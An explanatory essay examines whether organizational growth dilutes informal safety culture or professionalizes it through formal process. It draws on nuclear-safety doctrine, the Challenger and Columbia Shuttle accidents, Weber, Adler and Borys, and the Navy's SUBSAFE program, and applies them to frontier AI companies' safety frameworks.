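# Whether growth dilutes safety culture or professionalizes it through formal process

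## What does it mean to say that growth dilutes or professionalizes safety culture?

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that decide how people in an organization treat risk, especially when nobody is checking. A small organization working with a dangerous technology can depend on it almost entirely. The founders know the hazards, they hire people who share their concerns, and anyone with a doubt can raise it over lunch. An organization of several thousand people cannot run that way, so it hires safety specialists, writes procedures and sets up committees. Some observers think growth dilutes the original culture faster than anything can replace it. Others think growth professionalizes the culture by turning good intentions into lasting duties. Sceptics suspect that much of the new procedure exists for the record and leaves the risk unchanged.

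### The terms

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in a report on the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl. The phrase spread before anyone had settled what it meant. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), better known as INSAG-4, the group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear plant safety issues, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants. The agency's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, no longer mentions nuclear plants and could apply to any hazardous business.

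INSAG used "safety culture" to cover both a framework that managers build, consisting of policies, lines of responsibility, training and audits, and the attitude with which staff work inside it. Its members insisted on the attitude because they thought good practices were "not sufficient if applied mechanically". The dispute about growth is over whether the framework can make up for a loss of the attitude, so it helps to use a separate term for each. Formal safety process means written procedures, dedicated safety staff, compliance functions with defined duties, and review bodies, which are standing committees that examine a product before a decision to release it. Safety culture then has the narrower sense of shared habits and priorities.

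Safety climate, as distinct from safety culture, is what staff say in surveys about how seriously their organization takes safety. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016) describes a climate survey as a snapshot that gives an indication of the underlying culture, and notes that many studies of "culture" have measured climate. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) distinguish the two by how researchers study them, with observation and interviews for culture and questionnaires for climate.

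Much of the current argument concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their most visible formal safety process is the frontier safety framework, a published policy for managing severe risks from their strongest models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Typically, the policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, commits the company to testing for them, and lists the safeguards it must have in place before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting a deployment. The first frontier safety framework, published in September 2023, was voluntary. The European Union and California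 have since attached legal duties to these frameworks, part of what *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes as a general move from principles toward specific requirements.

### Three positions

In its strongest form, the dilution view holds that people pick up informal norms by working beside someone who already has them. When a company doubles in a year, half its staff are new, and many of them learn the job from people who arrived a few months earlier. Meanwhile the company has taken on investors, customers and rivals, and with them production pressure, in which deadlines, cost and competition push people to spend less time on safety. The consequences of a late launch are visible, but those of a skipped check usually aren't. After enough checks are skipped without harm, people start to see warning signs as ordinary, which sociologists call normalization of deviance. By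 the time the company introduces formal process, the people who run it may never have learned the reasons for it.

Former insiders are prominent among those who hold this view. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as its staff grew past 5,000, based on accounts from three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. Five people are a small sample for a company that size, and a spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remains true to its vision. But the complaint predates Anthropic. According to several former employees, the seven people who founded the company in 2021 had left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leadership did not take safety seriously enough.

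On the professionalization view, safety culture is fragile in a small founding team because an informal commitment lasts only while the people who hold it stay, agree with each other and keep winning arguments. A written duty with a named owner, a budget and a route to the board can outlast those people, and a large organization can afford specialists that a small one cannot. Nuclear safety experts have long held similar views. The IAEA's 1991 report says large organizations should keep independent internal units that monitor safety work and report to senior management. A 2002 IAEA follow-up, *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture*, treats a rule-based compliance culture as a prerequisite for a better safety culture.

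Anthropic makes a similar argument to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing. The filing describes a trust whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board, which should help the company balance profit against its public purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) extends the idea to third parties, who would assess the company's safety practices.

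Box-ticking means completing a safety procedure for the record without any effect on the risk it should reduce. People who object that formal process leads to box-ticking point out that outsiders such as regulators, investors and courts can check a document much more easily than they can check a risk, so they ask for documents and organizations supply them. Where box-ticking becomes routine, an organization accumulates safety clutter, meaning procedures and roles that are labeled as safety but make nothing safer.

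This objection draws on the concept of decoupling from organizational sociology. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and later Nils Brunsson, described it as a gap between an organization's formal rules and what its people do. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested one consequence on AI developers' frameworks. If companies keep up an appearance that differs from their conduct, unflattering changes to a framework should be harder to spot than flattering ones. Zhu compared successive versions with the companies' accounts of what they had changed. Those accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. This fits decoupling, but it concerns what companies disclose and only indirectly what their staff do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had seven experts grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026).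 The index similarly judged that several developers had published fuller frameworks but that these had "weak teeth".

### Why the positions are not opposites

A company can gain formal process while losing safety culture, and either one can help or harm the other. The IAEA's 2002 report describes three stages through which organizations typically pass. Safety begins as compliance with rules that outsiders impose, then becomes an organizational goal with targets and planned procedures. Eventually staff at every level share that goal and routinely work on it. In this account, rules come early and the culture builds on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives auditors of AI companies a similar scale from safety engineering, which runs from "pathological" cultures of blame and denial, through "reactive" and "bureaucratic" ones, to "proactive" and "generative" ones. A company may well reach the bureaucratic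 level, in the middle of the scale, and advance no further.

The IAEA's report also shows how rules can do harm. When an organization treats safety mainly as compliance, staff tend to see it as management's responsibility, so a new safety department may lead everyone else to think safety isn't their job. And when people see no value in a procedure, they start to work around it. The shortcut may be harmless, but the habit can spread to rules that matter.

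Culture also shapes process, as when a frank conversation improves a procedure. Schein (2014), an organizational psychologist, gave the example of doctors who did not wash their hands often enough, despite rules and persuasion. When someone brought groups of doctors together and sincerely asked them why, they talked about inconvenience and lost time. One result was the easy-to-use hand-washing boxes that now hang all over hospitals.

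Culture and process can therefore be strong or weak independently:

| | Weak formal process | Strong formal process |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong safety culture** | People catch problems because they care and know one another. The loss of a few key people can undo it. | Staff know the reasons for the procedures, use them, and report the ones that don't work. |
| **Weak safety culture** | Nobody is looking. A clean record is luck. | The documents are complete. Staff work around them, and decisions go ahead as they would have anyway. |

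A young organization with committed founders starts in the top left. The three positions are, in effect, forecasts of where it goes next. On the dilution view it drops to the bottom row, and any process it writes afterwards only moves it sideways. On the professionalization view it moves to the right and stays in the top row. The box-ticking objection is that many organizations which believe they have reached the top right are in the bottom right. (Plenty of organizations also start at the bottom left, and growth cannot dilute a culture that was never there.)

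Organizations in the two right-hand cells look much the same from outside because they publish the same kinds of document, and those documents reveal little about their culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies, and eight got 10% or less on risk culture. A company may have a good culture without writing about it, but someone who had only its framework could not tell.

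### Three changes that arrive together

"Growth" usually covers more people, more commercial pressure and more formality, but these can occur separately. A public hospital with no shareholders can double its staff, a company of forty people can depend on its next funding round to survive, and a regulator can require a tiny firm to write a full set of procedures.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If growth in headcount dilutes a culture, then slower hiring, better training and smaller teams should help. If the cause is commercial pressure, they will help much less, and protection has to come from control over money and launch dates. The 2024 Interconnects essay *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* argues that the cause is commercial pressure. It says the leading AI labs were coming to resemble big technology companies because the next generation of models costs so much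 to build, "not because the culture has changed". If that is right, a lab could drift in the same direction even if it kept all its original staff.

Case histories seldom let us separate these causes. In about five years, Anthropic grew from seven founders to more than 5,000 employees, reached a market value of about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, and acquired a trust, a safety framework and legal duties. If its decisions about risk got better or worse over that time, the chronology would not show which change was responsible. Organizations also tend to add process after something has gone wrong, so process and trouble occur together even where the process works. A rise in reported problems can mean either more problems or more willingness to report them.

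Witness accounts are also difficult to rely on, because people who leave over safety have more reason to talk than people who stay, and confidentiality agreements limit what either group can say. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, is unusually open about the limits of his account. He was a junior employee there, recalls a window of a few months, and warns that emotionally intense moments are overrepresented because they are easier to remember. He says he has very little idea what goes on inside the present company, now a "massive organization with many silos and secrets".

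### What each view predicts

Attitudes are hard to observe, but INSAG's members reasoned that they produce tangible signs, and they ended the IAEA's 1991 report with pages of questions for finding them. Four kinds of sign are especially useful for telling the three positions apart, and timing matters for all of them. A good early record should get worse if growth dilutes culture, and a patchy one should become steadier if growth professionalizes it. If formal process is only box-ticking, paperwork should grow without ever having had much effect.

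One sign is whether reviews ever change a decision. INSAG asked whether managers can identify changes that resulted from reviews. The professionalization view implies that review bodies have stopping authority, meaning the recognized power to delay or cancel a launch on safety grounds, and that they sometimes use it when doing so is expensive. Under box-ticking, every review ends in approval on schedule, while dilution means that objections that once stopped a project get overruled. A changed product or a delayed launch is better evidence than the number of vetoes, because a committee may never block anything if teams take it seriously and fix problems before they apply. It also helps to know who could stop a launch, which is not always clear. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership.

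Bad news should also reach senior managers. INSAG asked whether junior staff can take a safety concern directly to the plant manager, and whether they know they can. A founder who eats lunch with everyone hardly needs a reporting channel. On the dilution view, less bad news reaches the top as layers of management multiply, and leaders learn of problems late, perhaps from the press. If professionalization works, staff use formal channels that make up for the lost closeness. A box-ticking organization also has these channels, but staff avoid them or regret using them.

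A change of leaders is the hardest test of the professionalization view, because its supporters promise that formal process will make safeguards last. A safeguard that lapses when its sponsor leaves depended on that person's commitment, even if it was written down. Anthropic's arrangements have not yet faced this test. Two of its founders still serve as chief executive and president, and although its trust can elect most of the board, a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors, according to the Anthropic filing.

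Finally, resources should match duties. INSAG asked how the senior safety manager's standing compares with that of the heads of other functions, and what came of periodic reviews of the safety function's needs. On the dilution view, duties grow faster than the people and time available to carry them out, while on the professionalization view, budgets and seniority keep pace with the size of the risk. An organization is box-ticking if it keeps adding job titles and documents but nobody has the hours or expertise to find a problem. For an AI developer, resources also include computing power and days of testing before a launch, because even a well-staffed safety team will find few problems without either.

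## Why might informal safety norms weaken as an organization grows?

According to the dilution view, an influx of new people, production pressure and the normalization of deviance can all weaken informal safety norms. Specialized units may also lose information as they pass it to one another, and when many people share responsibility for a decision, each can assume someone else has checked it. Only the influx of new people depends directly on headcount. The other mechanisms can also operate in a shrinking organization, as they did in NASA's Space Shuttle program.

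### The arithmetic of tenure

Suppose an organization multiplies its headcount by *g* each year, and a fraction *a* of the people who were there at the start of the year leave before the end. If it began with N people, it ends the year with *g*N, of whom (1 − *a*)N were there before. The share of staff with less than a year's service is therefore 1 − (1 − *a*)/*g*. If both rates hold steady for several years, the share with at least *k* years' service is (1 − *a*)/*g* raised to the power *k*. With 10% of staff leaving each year, this gives:

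| Yearly growth in headcount | Staff with under one year's service | Staff with three years or more |
|---|---|---|
| None (*g* = 1) | 10% | 73% |
| 20% (*g* = 1.2) | 25% | 42% |
| Doubling (*g* = 2) | 55% | 9% |

The calculation assumes that no new hires leave in their first year. If some of the leavers are new hires, more of the longer-serving staff remain and newcomers make up a slightly smaller share.

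After three years, the company that doubles each year still has 73% of its original staff, but it is eight times as large. It has about six newcomers for every person with three years' service, whereas a company growing by 20% a year has three newcomers for every five such people. Anthropic grew from seven people to more than 5,000 in about five years, an average growth factor of 3.7 a year. A company that grew steadily at that rate would always have about three quarters of its staff in their first year.

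Growth is more likely to weaken norms that take a long time to learn. Anyone can learn in a week to file a report after a near miss, but learning to judge when a strange test result justifies stopping work may take years, and people mostly learn it by watching someone who can already do it. An organization can hire people who already have this judgment, or it can teach it deliberately. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program had trained more than 5,000 of its people since 1996 on the lessons of the 1986 Challenger shuttle accident, while NASA had not used any of its past accidents to mentor new engineers.

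The formula also treats all departures alike. Safety norms weaken more when the people who cared most about safety leave, as may have happened at OpenAI when Anthropic's founders left.

### Production pressure and drift

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained how production pressure can erode safety without anyone choosing to take more risk. He described everyday work as movement within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which people may lose control of the hazard.

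Inside this space, staff can do a job in many ways and constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers steadily push for efficiency, away from economic failure, and staff steadily look for ways to save effort, away from overload. Both pressures move work toward the third boundary. If nothing counters these pressures, practice will very likely migrate there, and an ordinary variation in somebody's behavior can then cause an accident.

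Backup protections make the drift harder to see. A hazardous system usually has several layers of defense, so when one person neglects one layer, nothing visible happens. How close that person is to causing an accident depends on what people in other departments have done to the remaining layers, which that person cannot see. In Rasmussen's example, the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and operation each tried to run their own part cost-effectively, and together they created the conditions for the accident. He thought that removing the particular trigger would have achieved little, because something else would have set off an accident.

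In Rasmussen's model, a safety culture counteracts the pressures of the work environment, and he warned that campaigns for safety culture work only while they continuously offset those pressures. So a founder's norms can fail even if they stay as strong as they were, because the pressure can increase. Growth can raise the pressure by bringing in investors and customers, and it adds departments that each see only part of the defenses. But Rasmussen blamed competition more than size. Managers at a small company with three months of cash left may put more pressure on staff than managers at a large, profitable one.

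Safety tends to lose out to performance partly because its results come late. In *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, Marais (2005) traced the apparent conflict between the two to their different time horizons, because organizations measure performance over the short term but observe safety only indirectly and over the long term. A manager who cancels a test sees the saving this month, but any resulting harm may come under a successor. This is quite likely in a fast-growing organization, where many people have recently changed jobs.

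Rasmussen's model can explain almost any accident afterwards, which weakens it as evidence. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift he described in simulations, which shows that his assumptions lead to his conclusion. We can tell whether a given organization is drifting only from its own records, and those for the Space Shuttle are unusually complete.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

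The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, gives the behavior of the Shuttle's O-rings in cold weather as her main example.

The O-rings were rubber seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that managers at NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, at first did not see that the joint's faulty design mattered, then did not fix it, and finally decided the danger was acceptable for flight.

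The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of its report that compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents, describes how engineers came to accept O-ring erosion. The designers had expected the joints to seal, so any erosion of an O-ring violated the specification. When erosion first appeared, engineers analyzed it and concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage. From then on, they treated similar erosion as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. If a Shuttle returned safely with worse erosion, they added that to their "experience base" and used it to justify further flights.

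NASA could have stopped accepting O-ring damage at several points before the Challenger accident. The Rogers Commission recorded that NASA had classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that they had no backup and that their failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. In January 1985 a Shuttle flew after three nights of unprecedented cold on the launch pad, and hot gas eroded a primary O-ring and reached the secondary one. Engineers realized that they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but getting it was a low priority because they believed that the second ring provided a backup and that such cold was unlikely to recur. That July, after a joint from another flight showed erosion of a secondary ring, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal restriction on further flights, but launches continued while engineers worked on a permanent fix. According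 to the Columbia board, officials also moved the joint to a lower category for parts with a backup, and in the month before Challenger's last flight they closed out the problem in the reporting system.

Nobody had to break a rule for this to happen. Managers approved the erosion, flight after flight, in Flight Readiness Reviews, the formal meetings at which NASA certified a Shuttle for launch. NASA had categories, waivers and signed reviews, and officials used them to record each step away from the original standard. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the dilution view, in which informal norms decay because nobody has written anything down.

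On the evening before the launch, with unusually cold weather forecast, 34 people at three sites joined a telephone conference. Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay. A NASA manager objected to the temperature limit they proposed, asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, where a senior vice president told them to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. The managers voted without the engineers, and the company withdrew its objection. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Engineers who still disagreed later testified that management's authority had intimidated them and that they lacked the figures to argue further. NASA had in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe, rather than asking for proof that it was safe.

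Marais counted Vaughan's account among three popular theories of organizational risk that offer useful insights but work poorly as a basis for assessing and managing risk. Part of the difficulty is that most anomalies in an experimental machine are harmless, and good flights between the bad ones gave NASA's staff mixed signals. NASA did stop flying, sometimes for months, when it found wiring faults or cracked parts that clearly threatened a mission, but the O-rings were dangerous partly because they looked like a nuisance.

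### Columbia and a safety organization without a voice

Seventeen years later the pattern recurred with a different part. Insulating foam had been coming off the Shuttle's external tank since the early flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster. Managers classified this as less serious than similar foam losses before it and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's next flight. On that flight in early 2003, foam struck the left wing about 82 seconds after launch, and Columbia and its crew were lost during re-entry.

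Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that draws the parallel, so it is less independent of her work than it looks. However, NASA's own records document the downgrading of the foam problem.

NASA's handling of safety after the Challenger accident is more useful evidence here. The Rogers Commission had called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programs it oversaw. NASA created a headquarters office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. Local safety units still got most of their money from the programs they oversaw, so the Shuttle program could decide how much safety work to pay for. The US General Accounting Office pointed this out in 1990 and an independent team raised similar concerns in 1999, but NASA kept the arrangement both times.

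The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003 the Shuttle program manager had a safety staff of one. The head of a safety division at the Johnson Space Center advised the Shuttle program on safety and also ran a prelaunch safety assessment for headquarters, so he had to give an independent opinion on his own activities. The board's investigators found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, although NASA officials had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of trouble. The Shuttle was flying with waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it, and more than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

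No safety representative took part in the Challenger teleconference because, as the board put it, "no one even thought to call them". During Columbia's flight, safety representatives attended the meetings of the debris team, the engineers supporting the mission and the managers in charge, where they listened and concurred. Reform had included them in these meetings, but they still depended on the program for funding and had no analysis of their own to contradict it.

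Information also got lost as it moved between units. Engineers studying the foam strike shortened their briefing for the mission's engineering support room to fit the schedule, and it still took 40 minutes. By the time it reached the Mission Management Team, which could have acted on it, it was a three-minute item that left out the engineers' doubts. Engineers at two NASA centers exchanged worried e-mails that never reached the team. When reporters later asked one group why it had not told program managers, it answered that people "need to stick to their expertise". Vaughan calls this kind of loss "structural secrecy". Each unit passes on what seems relevant from its own position, so information can be lost without anyone hiding it.

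Responsibility spread out in a similar way. Everyone responsible signed off at the end of a Flight Readiness Review, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that a process built on consensus in effect made no one accountable. Senior managers relied on the engineers' analysis, while many engineers were used to handing it over and letting managers decide. NASA also depended on its contractor Thiokol to assess the booster's risk, but Thiokol depended on NASA as a customer and did not want to be responsible for a delay.

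The foam analysis also shows how losing experienced people can affect a single team. Boeing, a contractor, had recently moved the job of running Crater, a computer model of debris damage, from California to Houston. NASA had predicted that the move would raise risk through 2003 because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. On Columbia's last mission, the Houston team worked without guidance from California for the first time. It applied Crater to a piece of foam about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for, and nobody contacted the California team for help.

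### How far NASA supports the dilution view

NASA's Shuttle program is weak evidence about growth in headcount, because its workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 people in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The program's budget also lost about 40% of its purchasing power over roughly a decade. The gap between the work and the resources grew, as did the number of organizational boundaries that information had to cross. A company that doubles its staff every year could have both problems, but it could also spend money to avoid them.

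An organization can lose some parts of its culture while keeping others. The board described organizational culture as a force that persists through reorganizations and the departure of key people, and NASA's confidence from the Apollo moon landings lasted for decades after the conditions that had justified it. But the less convenient Apollo-era habit of deferring to working engineers on technical questions gave way to following the chain of command. Because the flattering part of the founding culture survived, a survey that asked staff whether they were proud of NASA's safety culture might have missed the change entirely.

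### Small groups fail too

Defenders of formal process reply that the dilution view makes small organizations look safer than they are. A close-knit group can fall into groupthink, in which members keep doubts to themselves to preserve agreement, and a group that depends on one leader inherits that leader's mistakes. A small organization's safety record may look good only because it has had few chances to fail so far.

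NASA's history partly supports this reply. In the mid-1960s, often remembered as the agency's best years, its only safety program was what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called a "loose federation" of contractors and project offices. In January 1967, three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test of the first Apollo capsule. Congress required separate safety offices only after the fire.

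Several of the worst moments in the two Shuttle accidents also took place in small, informal settings, including the private discussion in which Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' advice. During Columbia's flight, the Mission Management Team met irregularly and ran its discussions loosely. Its chair had already decided that foam was a maintenance issue, and she was due to manage the next launch, which a serious finding would have delayed. A well-connected specialist in heat-resistant tiles had great influence on the team's view, although he lacked the expertise to judge damage to the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material. In informal discussions like these, status decides whose opinion counts. A start-up founder who raises the money, sets the launch date and judges the risk has the same conflict of interest as the chair, and perhaps nobody at the company is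 senior enough to point it out.

Informality had one success. The day after Columbia's launch, engineers at four NASA centers formed their own groups by e-mail and began working on the foam strike without orders. The accident investigation board took this as evidence that the agency's original technical culture had survived. Some of the engineers asked the Defense Department for pictures of the damaged wing. Program managers cancelled the request and apologized to the department because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels.

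## What can formal structure do that shared norms cannot?

Shared norms can make everyone in a group want a danger investigated, but they do not settle whose job that is or who can overrule whom. The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing had good judgment but no power to insist on them. Supporters of the professionalization view would have given a named person the right to order those pictures and had that person report to someone outside the Shuttle program.

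### From a founder's authority to an office

The sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, classified authority by people's reasons for accepting it. Traditional authority rests on long custom. Under charismatic authority, people obey a leader because they believe that person has exceptional qualities. Under legal authority, they obey rules, and they obey an official only within the limits of the official's post. In a purely charismatic group, nobody has a salary, a career or a defined area of responsibility, and the leader decides each case afresh. Under legal authority, an official has defined duties and technical training for them, but does not own the post, which passes to somebody else when the official leaves.

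Weber thought pure charismatic authority exists only while a movement is starting. Followers come to want regular incomes and secure positions, and eventually they lose the leader. The group may then search for a successor who shows prescribed signs, as in the choice of a Dalai Lama, or accept the person the old leader chose. Either way, people begin to accept the new leader because the group followed the right method. Weber called this change the routinization of charisma.

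Safety decisions in a young company can be charismatic in Weber's sense, as when staff stop an experiment because the founder has a bad feeling about it. The fit is imperfect because a founder is not a prophet and employees with contracts already work under legal authority, but Weber did not expect to find his types in pure form. If he was right, this arrangement would not last even without growth. It may therefore be more useful to compare different kinds of routine than to compare a large organization with its own early years, as the dilution view does. But Weber's account also poses a problem for the professionalization view, because staff build a permanent organization partly to secure their own positions, and their jobs may outlast the founder's purpose.

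### What written duties add

Formal structure can preserve a lesson after the people who learned it have left. An engineer may remember which test once gave a misleading result, but newcomers can't ask her after she retires. If she added a check to the procedure, they will probably carry it out, even if they don't know why it is there. In a company that doubles in size every year, the procedure may be the only way the lesson reaches most of the staff.

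Structure also gives particular people duties, which goodwill does not. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how Ontario, Canada, eliminated a government laboratory that tested drinking water. Private companies took over the testing, but nobody required them to report bacterial contamination to the responsible ministries. Officials who had once received warnings could now take silence to mean that the water was clean. When bacteria got into the water at Walkerton, 2,400 people fell ill and seven died. The accident had other causes too, and nobody involved intended harm.

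Dissent is easier when it is part of somebody's job. On the evening before Challenger's launch, silence counted as agreement. If a launch needs an independent reviewer's signature, it can't proceed until the reviewer explicitly agrees. NASA did collect signatures in its launch reviews, though, so a signature protects dissent only if the signer's budget and career don't depend on the program under review.

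Outsiders can also check a written promise. An investor or regulator cannot inspect a founder's intentions, but can ask whether a company ran a test it had promised to run. (Companies can then aim to satisfy the inspector, which is how box-ticking starts.)

### Rules that help and rules that force

Procedures don't work if staff ignore them, and research on how employees react to them has given contradictory results. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, Adler and Borys (1996) reviewed studies of formalization, the extent of written rules, procedures and instructions. Some studies linked it to stress, absences and a wish to leave. Others found that it made people's roles clearer and left them less alienated. Adler and Borys thought that researchers had paid too much attention to how many rules an organization had and too little to what kind. They distinguished enabling formalization, which helps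 committed people master their work, from coercive formalization, which managers use to try to extract effort and compliance from people they distrust.

They took the distinction from the design of machines. In the 1970s, Xerox photocopiers became so complicated that users walked away from paper jams. Xerox could not make a copier that never jammed, so it redesigned the machines to show users what had gone wrong and how to fix it. Adler and Borys argued that a procedure can help its users in the same way, and they identified four features that separate the enabling kind from the coercive kind:

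| Feature | Coercive example | Enabling example |
|---|---|---|
| **Repair:** users can fix a procedure that isn't working | At a firm certified to the ISO 9000 quality standard, engineers wrote procedures and workers had to sign them like contracts. Workers hid their workarounds. | At NUMMI, a California car plant using Toyota's methods, workers timed their own jobs and helped write the standard method. A deviation meant that someone needed training or the method needed revision. |
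| **Internal transparency:** users know the reasons for the steps | The same ISO 9000 firm gave operators instructions without the reasons behind them. | One organization's manual included the best past example of each document that a design team had to produce. Teams competed to get theirs in. |
| **Global transparency:** users see how their task fits into the whole | Under some suggestion schemes, employees don't know who will judge their idea or by what criteria. | NUMMI explained its criteria to all workers and let them follow a suggestion through review. |
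| **Flexibility:** users can adapt the procedure to the case | A manual fixes every step, and only a supervisor can approve skipping one. | A task force found that engineers secretly skipped steps, sometimes safely. It wrote four versions of the procedure, with guidance on choosing between them. |

Managers can use a procedure coercively even if it was designed to be enabling. At one company, managers used a system for tracking engineering changes against their own engineers and rival departments, until a senior manager insisted that such procedures be "tools, not weapons".

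Adler and Borys also argued that a procedure can enable employees only if they share its goals. This is a problem for the professionalization view, because if growth has filled a company with people who don't share the founders' concern for safety, its managers may be left with coercive rules, which invite workarounds. The theory explains how employees feel about procedures, but a procedure that everyone likes can still miss a hazard.

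### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, has run long enough to show whether formal structure can outlast the people who created it. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the program, notes that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board named SUBSAFE one of only three safety programs that could be models for NASA.

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. They found 14% substandard, which suggests the submarine had more than 400 bad joints.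 At least one probably failed and flooded the engine room, and salt water then shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface, probably because ice had blocked the air pipes.

According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, investigators found that the Navy had built all its nuclear submarines to two levels of standards, with very exacting tolerances for the power plant. The Navy could get very precise work where it demanded it, so a careless attitude throughout the submarine force would not explain the difference.

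The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months and issued its certification rules that December. The program covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if water gets in. Before a submarine can go to sea without restrictions, its builders must show that the design, materials, fabrication and testing meet written requirements.

They must show this with what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines it as a statement of fact based on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. A signed record of a weld test qualifies, but a probabilistic risk estimate does not, because usually nobody can verify it. If the record is missing, the submarine gets no certificate, however good the welder was, because an inspector who has never met the welder has no other way to know the weld is sound. This requirement also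 puts the burden of proof on the people who want to sail, the reverse of NASA's approach before Challenger's launch.

SUBSAFE separates technical decisions from cost and schedule. A program manager is responsible for a submarine's budget and delivery date, but can choose only among options that an independent technical authority finds acceptable. A separate safety and quality office audits the work. If any of the three finds a problem, it can halt certification until the problem is resolved. When program managers complain that the requirements will stop them from delivering submarines, the requirements stay in place, according to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. Leveson adds that the arrangement works only because top management supports it, so the authority to stop work still depends partly on the attitudes of a few senior people.

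SUBSAFE mixes what Adler and Borys call coercive and enabling formalization. Its requirements are non-negotiable, and staff need approval for any exception, which looks coercive. But about 80% of a typical audit team comes from other SUBSAFE facilities, and the auditors aim to make submarines safer without assigning blame. In annual training, staff learn the reasons for the rules, watch a film about Thresher, and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Duryea, in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, lists an exam that everyone must pass, from entry-level workers to three-star admirals. The Navy uses a formal requirement to teach the attitude that founders pass on in person.

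The structure still decayed over time. In the mid-1980s, after two decades without losing a certified submarine, a senior review group found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat standards as goals. The drift that Rasmussen described had happened inside a strict formal system. *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014) quotes Hyman Rickover, the admiral who led the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, warning that apathy can easily overturn good practices.

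The Navy found the problem before it lost a submarine, although several components had failed by then. Reviewers could compare what people were doing against a written standard. The Navy set up the independent safety and quality office in 1985, and from 1986 it audited whole facilities as well as individual submarines. It also started letting field staff audit headquarters. Staffing was harder to fix. Sullivan told Congress that his command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 for a net gain of only 300, and that he doubted it could keep providing adequate technical support.

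### Did SUBSAFE prevent sinkings?

Sullivan testified that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and only one in the next 40 years. That submarine, USS Scorpion, sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. It had no certificate from the SUBSAFE program, and the evidence suggests that the program would not have saved it.

This comparison makes the program look more effective than it should, because the loss rate had fallen before SUBSAFE began. The Naval History and Heritage Command lists only three accidental sinkings of commissioned submarines between the Second World War and the start of the program, or about one every six years. The last was Thresher's, which arguably should be left out because it prompted the program. That leaves two losses in about 18 years, compared with one in the next 40. Those numbers are too small to distinguish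 a large effect from a modest one. Cox (2018) notes in *H-019-3* that totals also depend on the counting method, because some submarines sank before the Navy commissioned them and others returned to service after salvage.

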